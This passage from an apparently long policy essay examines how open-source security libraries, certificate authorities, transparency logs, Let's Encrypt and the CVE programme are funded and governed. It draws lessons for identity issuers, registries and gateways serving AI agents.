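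The forks also suggest that OpenSSL became complex because it tried to serve everyone, including people with very old systems. The developers of each fork could drop users they didn't want to support. BoringSSL is the clearest case of a rich company paying for security and getting it on its own terms, since Google advises outsiders not to depend on it. OpenSSL was still the most common TLS library on public web servers five years after Heartbleed, so most users benefited more from the repair of the shared library than from the right to fork it.

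Underfunding probably didn't put the bug into OpenSSL, but it left too few people to find it and a library that others were reluctant to read. Oversight software could end up as badly inspected as OpenSSL was in 2014 if its budget is spent on new features or certificates.

### AI finds the flaws faster than people can fix them

In 2014 too few people were looking for flaws. By 2026 AI systems were finding them in large numbers, and there weren't enough people to deal with them. The security company AISLE used its AI system to find three of the four flaws that OpenSSL announced in September 2025, all twelve in January 2026 and five of seven in April. In an announcement by AISLE, Tomas Mraz, the OpenSSL Foundation's technology chief, welcomed such work and called independent research one of the most important sources of the library's security.

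OpenSSL has continued to need security fixes. In September it repaired a flaw that could leak a program's memory unencrypted, much as Heartbleed did, though The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) reported no attacks. On 1 December a new version fixed 16 more flaws, none rated above moderate, according to Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). This doesn't mean that OpenSSL is getting worse. The same is happening to wolfSSL, a competing library that a company develops and sells. One of its releases in 2026 fixed 22 flaws, more than it had previously reported in a whole year, according to wolfSSL. The company had evidently missed many flaws too, despite having paying customers.

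Each report takes up a maintainer's time, even if someone has already reported the same flaw. OpenSSL (2026) credits four separate reports, made between March and May, for one flaw that let attackers forge encrypted messages. Willy Tarreau, lead developer of the traffic-management software HAProxy, used to receive two or three security reports a week. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that by April 2026 he was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. HAProxy had to bring in more maintainers.

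The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because AI-written nonsense was overwhelming it, according to LWN. Good reports then replaced the nonsense, arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote that 15–16% of the reports described real security flaws. A maintainer still has to read the rest, although many of those now point to ordinary bugs. Stenberg warned that attackers can use the same tools and may find flaws before projects have time to fix them.

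AI can also write the repairs. Half of AISLE's findings in OpenSSL came with fixes that the project accepted. In November, *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that a single $1.2 million run had found hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel and written a patch for each. That is cheap compared with paying specialists to find them. But a maintainer must check that each patch works and doesn't break anything, and after xz Utils a project should not accept a stranger's code unread. The load on maintainers may fall if tools become good enough to check patches as well as write them. For now, 50 correct reports from a company are useful to a project but take weeks to handle.

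### Grants from the companies that build AI

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), also part of the Linux Foundation, succeeded CII. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists $5.8 million for 14 critical projects, an average of about $414,000. That might pay two experienced engineers at each project for a year. OpenSSF's technical council gave another $663,248 to its own technical projects, up from $100,000 in 2024. These sums are useful to the projects chosen, but OpenSSF scores the importance of 500,000 projects every month.

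Companies that develop AI provide some of the money for open-source security. Microsoft, Google and Amazon fund Alpha-Omega, a grant programme that paid for a security audit of OpenSSL (OpenSSL Foundation, 2024). AI companies also contribute work. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported several of the flaws that OpenSSL fixed in June 2026, and another researcher used Anthropic's model Claude to find the most serious one.

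These companies have good reasons to pay. They run a great deal of open-source software, so, like the large firm in the example, they would gain even if they covered the whole bill. Their products also generate many of the reports that maintainers now have to read. Grants for maintainers' wages would therefore help more than grants for further searching, at least where projects already have a backlog.

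Donors can stop giving grants, and they largely control where the money goes. Of the 20 people on OpenSSF's governing board, 18 work for companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. This is a modest risk for an encryption library like OpenSSL, because Microsoft wants it to be secure for much the same reasons as everyone else. The risk is greater for software that can stop Microsoft's agents, because donors that sell agents could pay for finding bugs in it but leave its revocation features unfunded.

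### Support contracts for oversight software

Support contracts suit some kinds of oversight software. A bank that runs a copy of a shared gateway needs someone to call if the gateway refuses every payment, and may need certified software to satisfy its regulator. It would probably pay $20,000 a year for both. With a written standard such as MCP, customers have less to buy. A live registry needs servers and on-call staff as well as programmers, which is a larger and more constant expense.

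The software's maintainers would also face competition, because an open licence lets any company sell support for the same code without paying for its upkeep. OpenSSL had an advantage because customers wanted its own developers, and Marquess wrote of clients who begged for Henson's time. If one gateway vendor employed all the leading maintainers, customers would sensibly buy support from that vendor, and the foundation that owned the project might receive nothing.

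For most faults, paying customers and other users want the same repair. Marquess thought that support contracts did more general good than any other commercial work, because the team would usually have fixed the reported problems anyway, though perhaps more slowly. The two groups' interests differ over old versions. In June 2026 OpenSSL fixed a flaw that might let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, but it provided the repair for two old versions to "premium support customers only". The rule is defensible because anyone may upgrade to a newer version for free, and the project needs something to sell. The same rule is riskier for a gateway, because a firm that fails to upgrade also endangers others. If an attacker uses an unrepaired gateway to redirect a payment, the timber supplier does not get its money. A gateway project could release urgent repairs to everyone and charge for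 advice, testing and quick answers.

The largest customers are a bigger worry. A gateway project might have $2 million in contract income, half of it from one cloud company that also sells agents. That company might ask for a setting that lets its agents' calls through whenever the gateway is overloaded. If the project refused and the company left, the project would lose five of its ten engineers. The company's membership fee at the Agentic AI Foundation gives it far less leverage. The project could limit each customer to a tenth of its income, or $200,000 here, but it would then need at least ten customers, and many more if they were small.

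OpenSSL's division into two bodies is a partial answer. Non-commercial users have their own organisation, the OpenSSL Foundation, which announced that users can vote for representatives on the business advisory committees of both the Foundation and the Corporation. But the Corporation wrote more than two-thirds of the contributions to the library that the project itself paid for in 2025, so most of the paid engineers work for the Corporation, which depends on commercial customers.

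People who don't pay for an encryption library can still expect it to serve them well, because the same code protects both ends of a connection. A gateway, however, also makes decisions about people who never chose it. If it wrongly refuses to pay the timber supplier, the supplier has no contract to cancel, and the maintainers could lose money by putting the supplier's complaint ahead of a paying customer's request.

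## Who disciplines a certificate authority that breaks the rules?

A certificate authority (CA) issues digital certificates vouching that a key belongs to a given website. Websites pay the CA, but their visitors suffer if it vouches for an impostor. This conflict of interest resembles that of gateway maintainers who must choose between a paying customer and a supplier who pays them nothing. The makers of browsers and operating systems deal with the CAs' conflict by refusing certificates from CAs that break the rules.

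### How a browser decides to trust a website

Suppose the furniture maker's bookkeeper visits the bank's website from a hotel. The bank has two matching keys: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Only the private key can make signatures that the public key will verify. The bookkeeper's browser therefore needs the bank's real public key, not one from a thief who controls the hotel's Wi-Fi. It gets the key in four steps:

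1. The bank applies to a CA, which checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking it to place a code on the website. The CA then signs a certificate containing the domain name, the bank's public key and an expiry date.
2. When the bookkeeper connects, the bank's server sends the certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. A thief could copy the certificate but could not make that signature.
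3. The browser checks the name, the date and the CA's signature. A CA normally signs with an intermediate key, which it has certified with a more closely guarded root key, so the browser follows the signatures back to the root.
4. The browser looks for that root in its root store, the list of roots that its maker accepts. If the root is missing, the browser shows a full-page warning.

Browser and operating-system makers use root programs to decide which certificate authorities (CAs) to trust. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires each CA to offer Chrome's users value that exceeds the risk of keeping it on the list of trusted CAs.

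Any CA in the browser's root store can vouch for almost any website, and the browser doesn't check which CA the bank chose, so a breach at any of them puts the bank at risk. If a store held 50 independent CAs, and each had a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Even choosing the most careful CA wouldn't reduce the bank's risk from the other 49. The bank can publish a list of the CAs it permits, but it relies on CAs rather than browsers to check the list, so the list doesn't help against a CA that an intruder controls.

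CAs also compete for customers, the websites that pay for certificates and want them quickly and cheaply. Strictness annoys these websites, and the people endangered by a lax CA are mostly not its customers. In a 2024 debate on Mozilla's public mailing list, Mike Shaver wrote that a CA's "primary responsibility is to the web's users, not to its customers". Another participant doubted that shareholders would accept this or that national laws would support it. CAs have this duty mainly because browser makers can enforce it.

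### DigiNotar and the Gmail user who saw a warning

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included government ministries, lawyers and notaries. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) traced how an intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed one that covered Google's websites and did not warn the public.

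Attackers then used that certificate to pose as Google to about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. They could have read those people's email and collected their passwords. On 28 August, 49 days after the first false certificate was issued, a Gmail user posted on a Google help forum that Chrome had shown a warning. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own websites, so the same attack on another company's site might have gone unnoticed for longer.

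Browser makers acted within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons for removing the CA completely: DigiNotar had not reported the breach, attackers were using the fraudulent certificates, and nobody knew how many existed. Investigators identified 531, but there may have been more, because the intruder had controlled all eight certificate-issuing servers and tampered with the logs stored on them. A Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

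Mozilla treated Comodo, another CA that intruders had tricked into issuing false certificates that year, much more gently because Comodo reported the problem at once. Leniency for prompt reporting makes sense whatever the CA's size, since a CA that expects the same punishment either way has little reason to report. Some readers still suspected that Mozilla was lenient because Comodo was too big to remove.

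Mozilla's decision had one serious flaw. It exempted DigiNotar's certificates for official websites at the request of the Dutch government, a major customer of the CA, which believed they were safe. The government withdrew that assurance after an audit a few days later, and Mozilla then ended the exemption. Until then, Firefox users were relying on servers that the intruder had also reached.

### How public logs expose false certificates

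Google engineers went on to design Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs in which anyone can look up the certificates that CAs issue. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a near-identical draft to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry soon, typically within a day. The CA includes the timestamps in the finished certificate.
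3. The browser rejects a certificate that lacks enough timestamps from logs its maker recognises.
4. The log adds the entry to a hash tree and publishes a new signed root fingerprint. It accepts additions but no changes or deletions.
5. Monitors, which are programs that domain owners and security companies run, search the new entries for certificates that nobody requested.

The Agent Name Service uses the same kind of tree. In a small log with eight certificates, A to H, the log's software hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs to get AB, CD, EF and GH. It hashes those in pairs to get ABCD and EFGH, then hashes these two together to get the root.

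To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes D, AB and EFGH. A checker hashes C, combines the result with D to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, then combines that with EFGH and compares the result with the signed root. A forger would have to find a different certificate that led to the same root, which is practically impossible.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to a proof, so a proof for about a billion entries has about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up about 960 bytes, while a list of all billion hashes would take up about 32 gigabytes.

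A dishonest operator might try to remove an embarrassing entry. To rule this out, a checker can ask for a short consistency proof, which shows that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. The operator could still show different trees to different people, so checkers also have to compare the roots they receive.

Certificate Transparency doesn't stop a certificate authority from issuing a false certificate, and a logged one works until someone notices it and gets it blocked. But if browsers had required logging in 2011, the intruder at DigiNotar would have had to either publish the false Google certificate or use one that browsers rejected. Google could have discovered a published certificate in about a day, instead of seven weeks later when a Gmail user complained.

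### Symantec was too big to remove quickly

Symantec owned several of the oldest CAs, including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In September 2015 Google learned that Thawte had created a certificate for google.com without permission. SecurityWeek reported that the certificate had turned up in Certificate Transparency (CT) logs. Symantec said it had issued 23 such certificates for testing. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found more in the logs with "a few minutes of work". After a second audit, Symantec admitted to another 164 certificates for real domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

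Google imposed a mild penalty, requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016, which made further mistakes easier to find. Andrew Ayer found more mistakes in January 2017, according to *The start of the end for Symantec cert trust on Google's Chrome* (Kiledjian, 2017). Böck explained that Symantec had let other companies, including Crosscert of South Korea, issue certificates without proper supervision. Symantec at first reported 127 suspect certificates, but the total rose to at least 30,000 under questioning.

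In March 2017, Google proposed removing trust in Symantec's certificates gradually because immediate removal would have broken too much of the web. Symantec had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in early 2015, and its certificates accounted for 42% of the checks that Firefox made. The 42% overstates the share of websites at risk because it counts busy sites many times. Even so, Google feared that so many warnings would teach people to ignore them.

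Google settled its final plan in July 2017, after a public debate. *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) also reported that Symantec would sell its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome first rejected new certificates from the old system, then the riskiest old ones, and finally all the rest in October 2018. The last step came 21 months after Ayer's discovery and three years after the google.com certificate.

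Nobody has shown that attackers used Symantec's faulty certificates, although Kiledjian noted that nobody could rule it out. Website owners suffered most of the visible disruption because they had to find replacements. One of them complained in Google's discussion that the earlier removal of StartCom, a cheap CA, had destroyed his sites over a dispute he had no part in. Such complaints are fair, but the same argument would justify keeping any CA with enough customers. The delay was reasonable while no attack was known, but an attack like the one in Iran would have forced Google to choose between exposing its users and cutting them off from much of the web.

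### Entrust and a missing link

Entrust lost its place as a trusted certificate authority (CA) over an error that alone endangered almost nobody. Van Brouwershaven (2024), writing for the company in *Entrust*, reported that Ryan Dickson, a Google employee acting in a personal capacity, had noticed certificates without a required link to the CA's policies. The error affected about 26,668 of Entrust's extended validation certificates, for which a CA also checks the customer's legal identity.

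The rules required Entrust to revoke the faulty certificates within five days. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024), Entrust at first kept issuing them and declined to revoke those it had already issued, arguing that the omission was harmless and that revocation would hurt customers. It also proposed changing the rule. Entrust gave way after strong criticism, but by 1 May it had revoked only 55% of the certificates.

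After similar incidents in 2020, Entrust had promised to revoke certificates on time and to encourage customers to automate replacements. Participants on Mozilla's list now accused it of charging extra for automation. If they were right, Entrust was earning money from the manual processes it blamed for the delays.

On 27 June, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and broken commitments. The cut-off eventually took effect on 11 November. DigiCert's *Google Chrome and Mozilla to Distrust New Issuance of Entrust Certificates* reports that Apple and Mozilla followed with cut-offs later that month. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson, expressed disappointment but conceded that "we understand what led us here".

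Chrome kept accepting certificates Entrust had issued before the cut-off. It identified them by their timestamps from CT logs, which are harder to falsify than the date a CA writes in a certificate. Website owners could therefore wait until a certificate expired before changing CA, and visitors saw warnings only if an owner ignored the deadline.

The newsletter webpki had argued that Entrust's record was not yet bad enough for removal and that root programs had milder options. The missing link alone would certainly not have justified removal. But the rule Entrust broke exists for emergencies when thousands of websites need new certificates within days. A CA that puts its customers' convenience first when a fault is harmless may well do the same when the fault is dangerous, and the browser maker would find out too late.

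### The removals of 2025 and 2026

Google used the same method against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, announcing on 30 May 2025 that Chrome would reject certificates they issued after 31 July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cited repeated compliance failures and a lack of measurable progress. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, called it part of a familiar pattern. The issuer names that Google told website owners to look for included that of Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, so an American company was deciding whether most browsers would accept certificates carrying a foreign government's name.

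Several removals in 2026 were closer to maintenance than to punishment. On 1 July Chrome dropped three DigiCert roots because Google now wants roots that serve only websites, rather than roots that also support uses such as signing software (DigiCert, *Google Chrome Root Removal*, 2026). Nine days later Google told Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, that it was breaking the same rule (clopez, *Firmaprofesional*, 2026). Mozilla's April changes retired some roots because of their age and others at the request of the CAs (Wilson, *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*, 2026).

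| CA | Public warning or decision | When trust ended | Known harm to web users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Warning on 28 August 2011 | Within days, for all certificates | Attackers intercepted traffic from about 300,000 people |
| Symantec | Ayer's report on 19 January 2017 | In stages, ending in October 2018 | No confirmed attack |
| Entrust | Google's decision on 27 June 2024 | November 2024, for new certificates only | No confirmed attack |
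| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | Google's decision on 30 May 2025 | August 2025, for new certificates only | No confirmed attack |

Browser makers now often act before anyone is harmed. DigiCert, which gains customers when browsers stop trusting a rival, counted 14 CAs that major browsers had distrusted between 2011 and 2024, and attributed about two-thirds of the decisions to poor handling of compliance. Acting early is good for web users, but it requires more judgement, because a pattern of broken commitments is harder to measure than a security breach.

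### The CA/Browser Forum and the power to act without it

CAs and browser makers write common rules at the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body. Its members vote either as certificate issuers, which are the CAs, or as certificate consumers, which are mostly companies that make browsers and operating systems. A ballot needs support from at least two-thirds of the issuers and more than half of the consumers, not counting abstentions. If 30 CAs and four browser makers voted, a ballot would need 20 CAs and three browser makers, so either 11 CAs or two browser makers could block it.

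CAs can vote down a rule, but browser makers can still impose it. In 2019 the browser makers supported a ballot to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398, but most CAs voted against it and it failed. A few months later, Apple announced that its software would reject longer-lived certificates issued from September 2020, and the other browser makers followed. No CA could sell a certificate that failed on iPhones, so the 398-day limit took effect despite the vote.

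By April 2025 the CAs were less willing to resist. Apple proposed a further cut to the maximum certificate lifetime, and no member voted against it, though a few CAs abstained. Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, reports that the limit falls to 200 days from March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days by March 2029. CAs will also have to check more often that a customer still controls its domain, because by March 2029 they may reuse a check for only 10 days.

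Under the old 398-day limit, a company with 100 certificates had to make roughly 92 replacements a year. The 200-day limit about doubles that, and a 47-day limit will require at least 777, which is practical only with automation. In return, a stolen key or a mistakenly issued certificate stops working sooner.

Shorter certificate lifetimes also make gradual distrust much faster. An Entrust certificate issued on the last permitted day, 11 November 2024, could have lasted until mid-December 2025. With a 47-day limit, it would have expired by 28 December 2024. Google made a similar argument in 2017 for limiting new Symantec certificates to nine months, so that the whole web could move away from Symantec within that time if necessary. A large CA's size will therefore protect it less.

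Under Google's root policy, no single organisation, including Google, can grant exceptions to the Forum's requirements. But Google can add stricter ones, and the policy leaves important decisions to its "sole discretion". For example, by September 2027 each CA may keep only two roots in Chrome's store. CAs cannot outvote Google on such rules, but they can influence them by persuasion. Google's *Moving Forward, Together* says CAs' feedback changed an earlier proposal to limit the age of roots.

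### Should a few browser makers have this power?

In a comment on Mozilla's announcement about DigiNotar, Ken Dawber objected that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner" and that outsiders should decide such cases. His objection is stronger today. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla run the root programs that matter most to websites, and Google's Chrome alone has roughly two-thirds of the browser market. Google also runs a certificate authority, Google Trust Services, and some of the main Certificate Transparency logs, and it decides which logs Chrome recognises.

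Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied to Dawber that no CA has a right to a place in Mozilla's products and that users who disagree "are free to use another browser". This is partly convincing, because a browser maker can lose users by being too strict as well as too lenient. Trusting a dangerous CA puts its users at risk, and removing a useful one shows them warnings that a competing browser doesn't. Google noted in 2017 that when only one browser distrusts a CA, people often blame the browser. A CA, by contrast, mostly loses customers by being too strict.

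But few people choose a browser for its root store, and most have never heard of one. Switching browsers may not change the root store either. Apple's rules prevent Chrome on iPhones from using Google's root store, so an iPhone user who moves from Safari to Chrome still relies on Apple's choices. Website owners have even less choice, because they need a certificate that works in every major browser.

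The browser makers are also less independent than their four separate lists of trusted authorities suggest. When Google settled its dates for distrusting Symantec's certificates, Gerv (2017), writing for Mozilla, told Mozilla's policy mailing list that it would accept those dates by default. Acting earlier would have made Mozilla the first to break websites. Mozilla has also long earned most of its income from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine.

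Google's ownership of a CA is a conflict of interest, but there is little sign that it has affected these decisions. In a 2017 forum thread by sahsanu, in *[OffTopic] Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, someone half-jokingly asked whether Google was attacking Symantec because Google was starting its own CA. Another participant answered that Symantec's failure to follow the rules was a more likely reason. The public evidence supports that answer, since Symantec admitted to thousands of bad certificates. Google also has far more to gain from people trusting Chrome than from selling certificates.

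A harder test would be a serious failure by Google's own CA. Google would have to decide whether to remove it from Chrome, and might be tempted to give it more time than it gave Entrust. But Mozilla, Apple or Microsoft could each remove it without Google's agreement, and websites would soon leave a CA whose certificates failed in Safari. Each major root program can therefore punish any CA, including one owned by a rival browser maker.

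Dawber's complaint about due process is still valid. CAs must report incidents in public, so outsiders can check the evidence, and Entrust had about three months to defend itself. But neither Entrust nor its customers could appeal the decision to an independent body with the power to reverse it. A company can keep trusting a removed CA on its own computers, which helps with internal systems but not with a public website.

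### What carries over to AI agents

The most useful lesson for agents is to separate the body that issues identities from the bodies that decide whether to accept them. DigiNotar could revoke its false certificates but had good reason to keep quiet about them. Browser makers could stop trusting its certificates without its consent. Similarly, the furniture maker's bank could stop accepting credentials from an issuer of agent identities that repeatedly vouched for impostors.

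Removing an authority that breaks the rules works only if there are several issuers. Google took 21 months to remove Symantec because so many websites used it. If one registration authority had issued the identities of every purchasing agent, a bank that removed it would stop all of them. Rules for agent identities should therefore encourage a second and third issuer early, while switching issuers is still easy.

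Public logs would also help. The timber supplier could watch a log for agents registered under its domain and object to any it didn't recognize, as Google did with Thawte's certificate. But the logs should cover identities and revocations, not the agents' actions, since competitors could use a public record of the furniture maker's payments to learn what it buys and from whom. The logs also wouldn't help detect a correctly identified agent that pays the wrong invoice.

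Gradual distrust would need adjusting for agents. On the web, old certificates keep working after the cut-off, which gives their owners time to move. Agents' credentials may last only an hour, so removing an issuer would stop its customers' agents almost at once. Those customers would need notice before the cut-off. Google gave Chunghwa Telecom's and Netlock's customers about two months, which would probably be enough for a furniture maker to find another issuer and get its bank to accept the new credentials.

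The bodies that accept credentials should still be able to remove an issuer instantly in an emergency like DigiNotar's. If an intruder is creating false supplier agents to collect payments, each hour of notice costs victims money they may never recover. These bodies should agree in advance what counts as an emergency, so that a large issuer can't negotiate for more time during one.

### Who would play the browser's part?

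A browser is well placed to enforce rules because it acts for the person at risk and checks every connection that person makes. Its maker can also change the list of trusted CAs through an update. No single product does all of this for agents, but agent applications come closest. For example, when the furniture maker's purchasing agent receives an invoice from a supplier's agent, the application could check whether a trusted issuer had identified the sender.

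OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all make such applications and sell agents. They could probably protect their own customers from impostors reasonably well, because a customer who loses money to a false supplier may leave. They have less reason to be fair to an issuer that mainly serves a competitor's agents. Google gains little when another CA fails, but a seller of agents could gain a lot from removing such an issuer, because some of the competitor's customers might switch if its agents became unreliable for a month.

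Banks have different interests. A bank that accepts a false agent may have to refund the payment, and one that rejects too many honest agents annoys its customers and loses fees. Banks are therefore better judges of which agents may pay, though they might be too cautious about a new issuer with no record. But they have no influence over agents that send messages or change files without paying for anything.

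Sellers of agents could reasonably keep some of the lists if issuers also needed acceptance from bodies that don't sell agents, and if anyone who removed an issuer published the evidence. The web has a rough version of this, since a CA must satisfy both Google, which runs its own CA, and Mozilla, which has none to protect. For the furniture maker's payments, both the application's maker and the bank might have to accept an agent's identity. OpenAI could then remove a bad issuer from its list, but it couldn't keep its own failing issuer in business if the banks refused to accept it.

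## Who pays for a trust service that must run all the time?

Public logs, registries and revocation lists have to run all the time, so somebody has to keep paying for them. When OpenSSL was short of money, websites' own copies of the library kept working. But if a registry of agents' identities ran out of money, its servers would stop, and every firm that consulted it would lose access at once.

Staff often cost more than servers. Packagist.org distributes ready-made software components, called packages, to PHP programmers. Donors provide much of its bandwidth and hosting, but Packagist says its largest cost is staff. Its staff help publishers who have lost their login devices, mediate disputes over package names and remove malicious releases in the middle of the night. Keeping one engineer at work around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs even without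 allowing for holidays. A certificate authority also has to pay for regular audits.

Users rarely notice this work unless it fails, so a well-run service can have trouble convincing anyone that it needs money.

### What 99.9% uptime means for agents

A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. The furniture maker's payment might depend on five services: the identity issuer, the registry, the revocation list, the gateway and the bank. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five are up together about 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵), and at least one is down for about 44 hours a year.

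| Uptime of each service | Yearly outage, one service | Yearly outage, any of five services |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88 hours | 429 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 44 hours |
| 99.95% | 4.4 hours | 22 hours |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 4.4 hours |

Suppose agents make 10,000 payments an hour, and their gateways check each one with a shared revocation service that is down for 8.8 hours a year. The outages would delay about 88,000 payments if the gateways fail closed, or let them through unchecked if they fail open. If the service normally stops one payment in 1,000, about 88 of the unchecked payments would be bad. But an attacker could cause an outage by flooding the service with requests, then send thousands of false invoices during it.

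The length of each outage also matters. The 8.8 hours could be 526 one-minute outages or a single outage lasting a working day. If the outages last a minute each, a gateway that fails closed can recover by retrying, but one that fails open gives a thief 526 opportunities.

### A charity that serves 762 million websites

Let's Encrypt is the best evidence that a nonprofit can run a trust service on a very large scale. It is a certificate authority that issues free certificates, and it is run by a US charity, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). According to ISRG (2025), Let's Encrypt served 762 million websites in 2025, up from 492 million a year earlier, and on some days it issued ten million certificates. When it started, browsers loaded only 39% of pages over encrypted connections. The share is now over 95% in many parts of the world, though Let's Encrypt is only partly responsible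 for the increase.

ISRG's 25 staff, including 15 engineers, work on Let's Encrypt and other projects. Its budget was about $7.9 million in 2024, according to *INTERNET SECURITY RESEARCH GROUP*, a profile on the nonprofit data site Impala. Let's Encrypt accounted for about half of ISRG's spending in the first ten months of 2025. If the budget stayed the same that year, the service cost about $4 million, or half a cent per website.

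The service is this cheap because software does nearly all the work. A program on the website's server proves control of the domain, collects the certificate and later renews it. An agent registry could automate the same check, but it would need people for judgements such as whether an agent's owner is a real company.

Sponsorships supplied 40% of ISRG's income in the same ten months, grants 24% and contributions 23%, so 87% came from people and organisations that could stop giving. Four of ISRG's ten directors work for Cisco, OVHcloud, Mozilla or AWS. The AWS director, David Nalley, also chairs the Agentic AI Foundation's board. The sponsors' influence is a modest worry here, because a hosting company such as OVHcloud and its customers both want free certificates that work everywhere.

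Most websites that use Let's Encrypt would keep working if it went down for a day. Its standard certificates last 90 days, and ISRG advises renewing them about two-thirds of the way through. A website that follows this advice always has at least 30 days left on its certificate. That margin will shrink to 15 days when Let's Encrypt moves to 45-day certificates in 2028, and it is already only two days for the optional six-day certificates.

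By the same rule, an agent credential that lasted an hour would have a margin of 20 minutes. If the issuer went down, the first agents would stop after 20 minutes and all of them within the hour. Short-lived credentials therefore require a much more reliable issuer. They also have to be renewed more often, and a free service earns nothing extra for the additional renewals.

### Why Let's Encrypt stopped answering revocation queries

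Until August 2025, the certificate authority Let's Encrypt ran a service that browsers used, while connecting to a website, to check whether the site's certificate was still valid. The service used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). At the start of 2025, it answered more than four billion queries a day, or about 50,000 a second.

Let's Encrypt ended its OCSP service mainly because of privacy, according to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025). Each query revealed to the certificate authority which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Let's Encrypt did not keep this information, but its *Ending OCSP* warned that the law could compel an authority to collect it. The service also used "considerable resources" every year.

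These queries added little security. Browsers generally accepted a certificate if the check got no answer, as Helme explains in *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025*, so an attacker who could intercept a connection could often defeat the check by blocking the query. Website owners could ask browsers to require proof that their certificates were good, but few did, because an outage at the certificate authority could then take down their sites. The fear was reasonable, since the services answering these queries had a reputation for being overloaded and unstable, according to heise online's *Schedule published*.

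Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only in certificate revocation lists, which are signed files of the certificates it has withdrawn. A browser maker can collect the lists from every authority and send its users a condensed copy. The authority never learns who visits which website, and if it goes down for an hour, browsers still have the latest copy. The drawback is that a browser will miss new revocations until its copy is updated.

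ISRG reported no major fallout from the change, but in *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP*, a user complained that automatic renewals were failing because Let's Encrypt no longer accepted requests for certificates that required OCSP. Someone who pays nothing for a service has no contract to enforce when the operator withdraws part of it.

Revocation lists also protect only the software that checks them. In October 2026, eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, was found to have created eight intermediate certificates in a way that let anyone work out their private keys. Browsers blocked the certificates through revocation lists, but developers of dozens of other programs had to release new versions, as Nesbitt reported in *This Week in Package Management* (2026). The 7 November issue cited a report that GitHub's public macOS machines for building software still accepted the certificates.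 Agents often connect to websites through this kind of software instead of a browser, so a bank that revoked an agent's access would need to know which programs check revocation lists.

### The contract that nearly ended the CVE programme

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a reference number, so that people who find, repair and scan for flaws can tell they mean the same one. Almost every security team uses these numbers, but the programme has depended on a single funder, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which contracts MITRE, an American nonprofit, to run it.

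On 15 April 2025, news spread that the contract would expire the next day and that the government might not renew it. Security professionals warned that a lapse would severely hamper their work and help criminals, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025). Existing records would have survived, but it was unclear who would coordinate the numbering of new flaws.

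At the last minute, CISA extended MITRE's contract to run the CVE programme. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* put the contract's value at $57.8 million and the extension at 11 months. Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) includes a statement from MITRE thanking the government for finding "incremental funding". The Record later reported that the contract paid for the programme's website and only about a dozen analysts. Many of the companies that used CVE numbers could easily have afforded those salaries.

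Some members of the CVE programme's board set up a CVE Foundation, which would make CISA one of several contributors. CISA responded with two documents that appeared to assert its control. daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* reports that the EU launched a separate database and private firms reserved blocks of CVE numbers. These alternatives reduce the danger from another lapse. But if two catalogues give the same flaw different numbers, users lose much of the benefit of a shared catalogue.

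The CVE program's funding is no longer in immediate danger. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract to remove the expiry date that had caused the panic, and sources said the money had apparently moved to a protected line in CISA's budget, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). But even members of the CVE board find the contract opaque, so outsiders have little way to tell how secure the money is.

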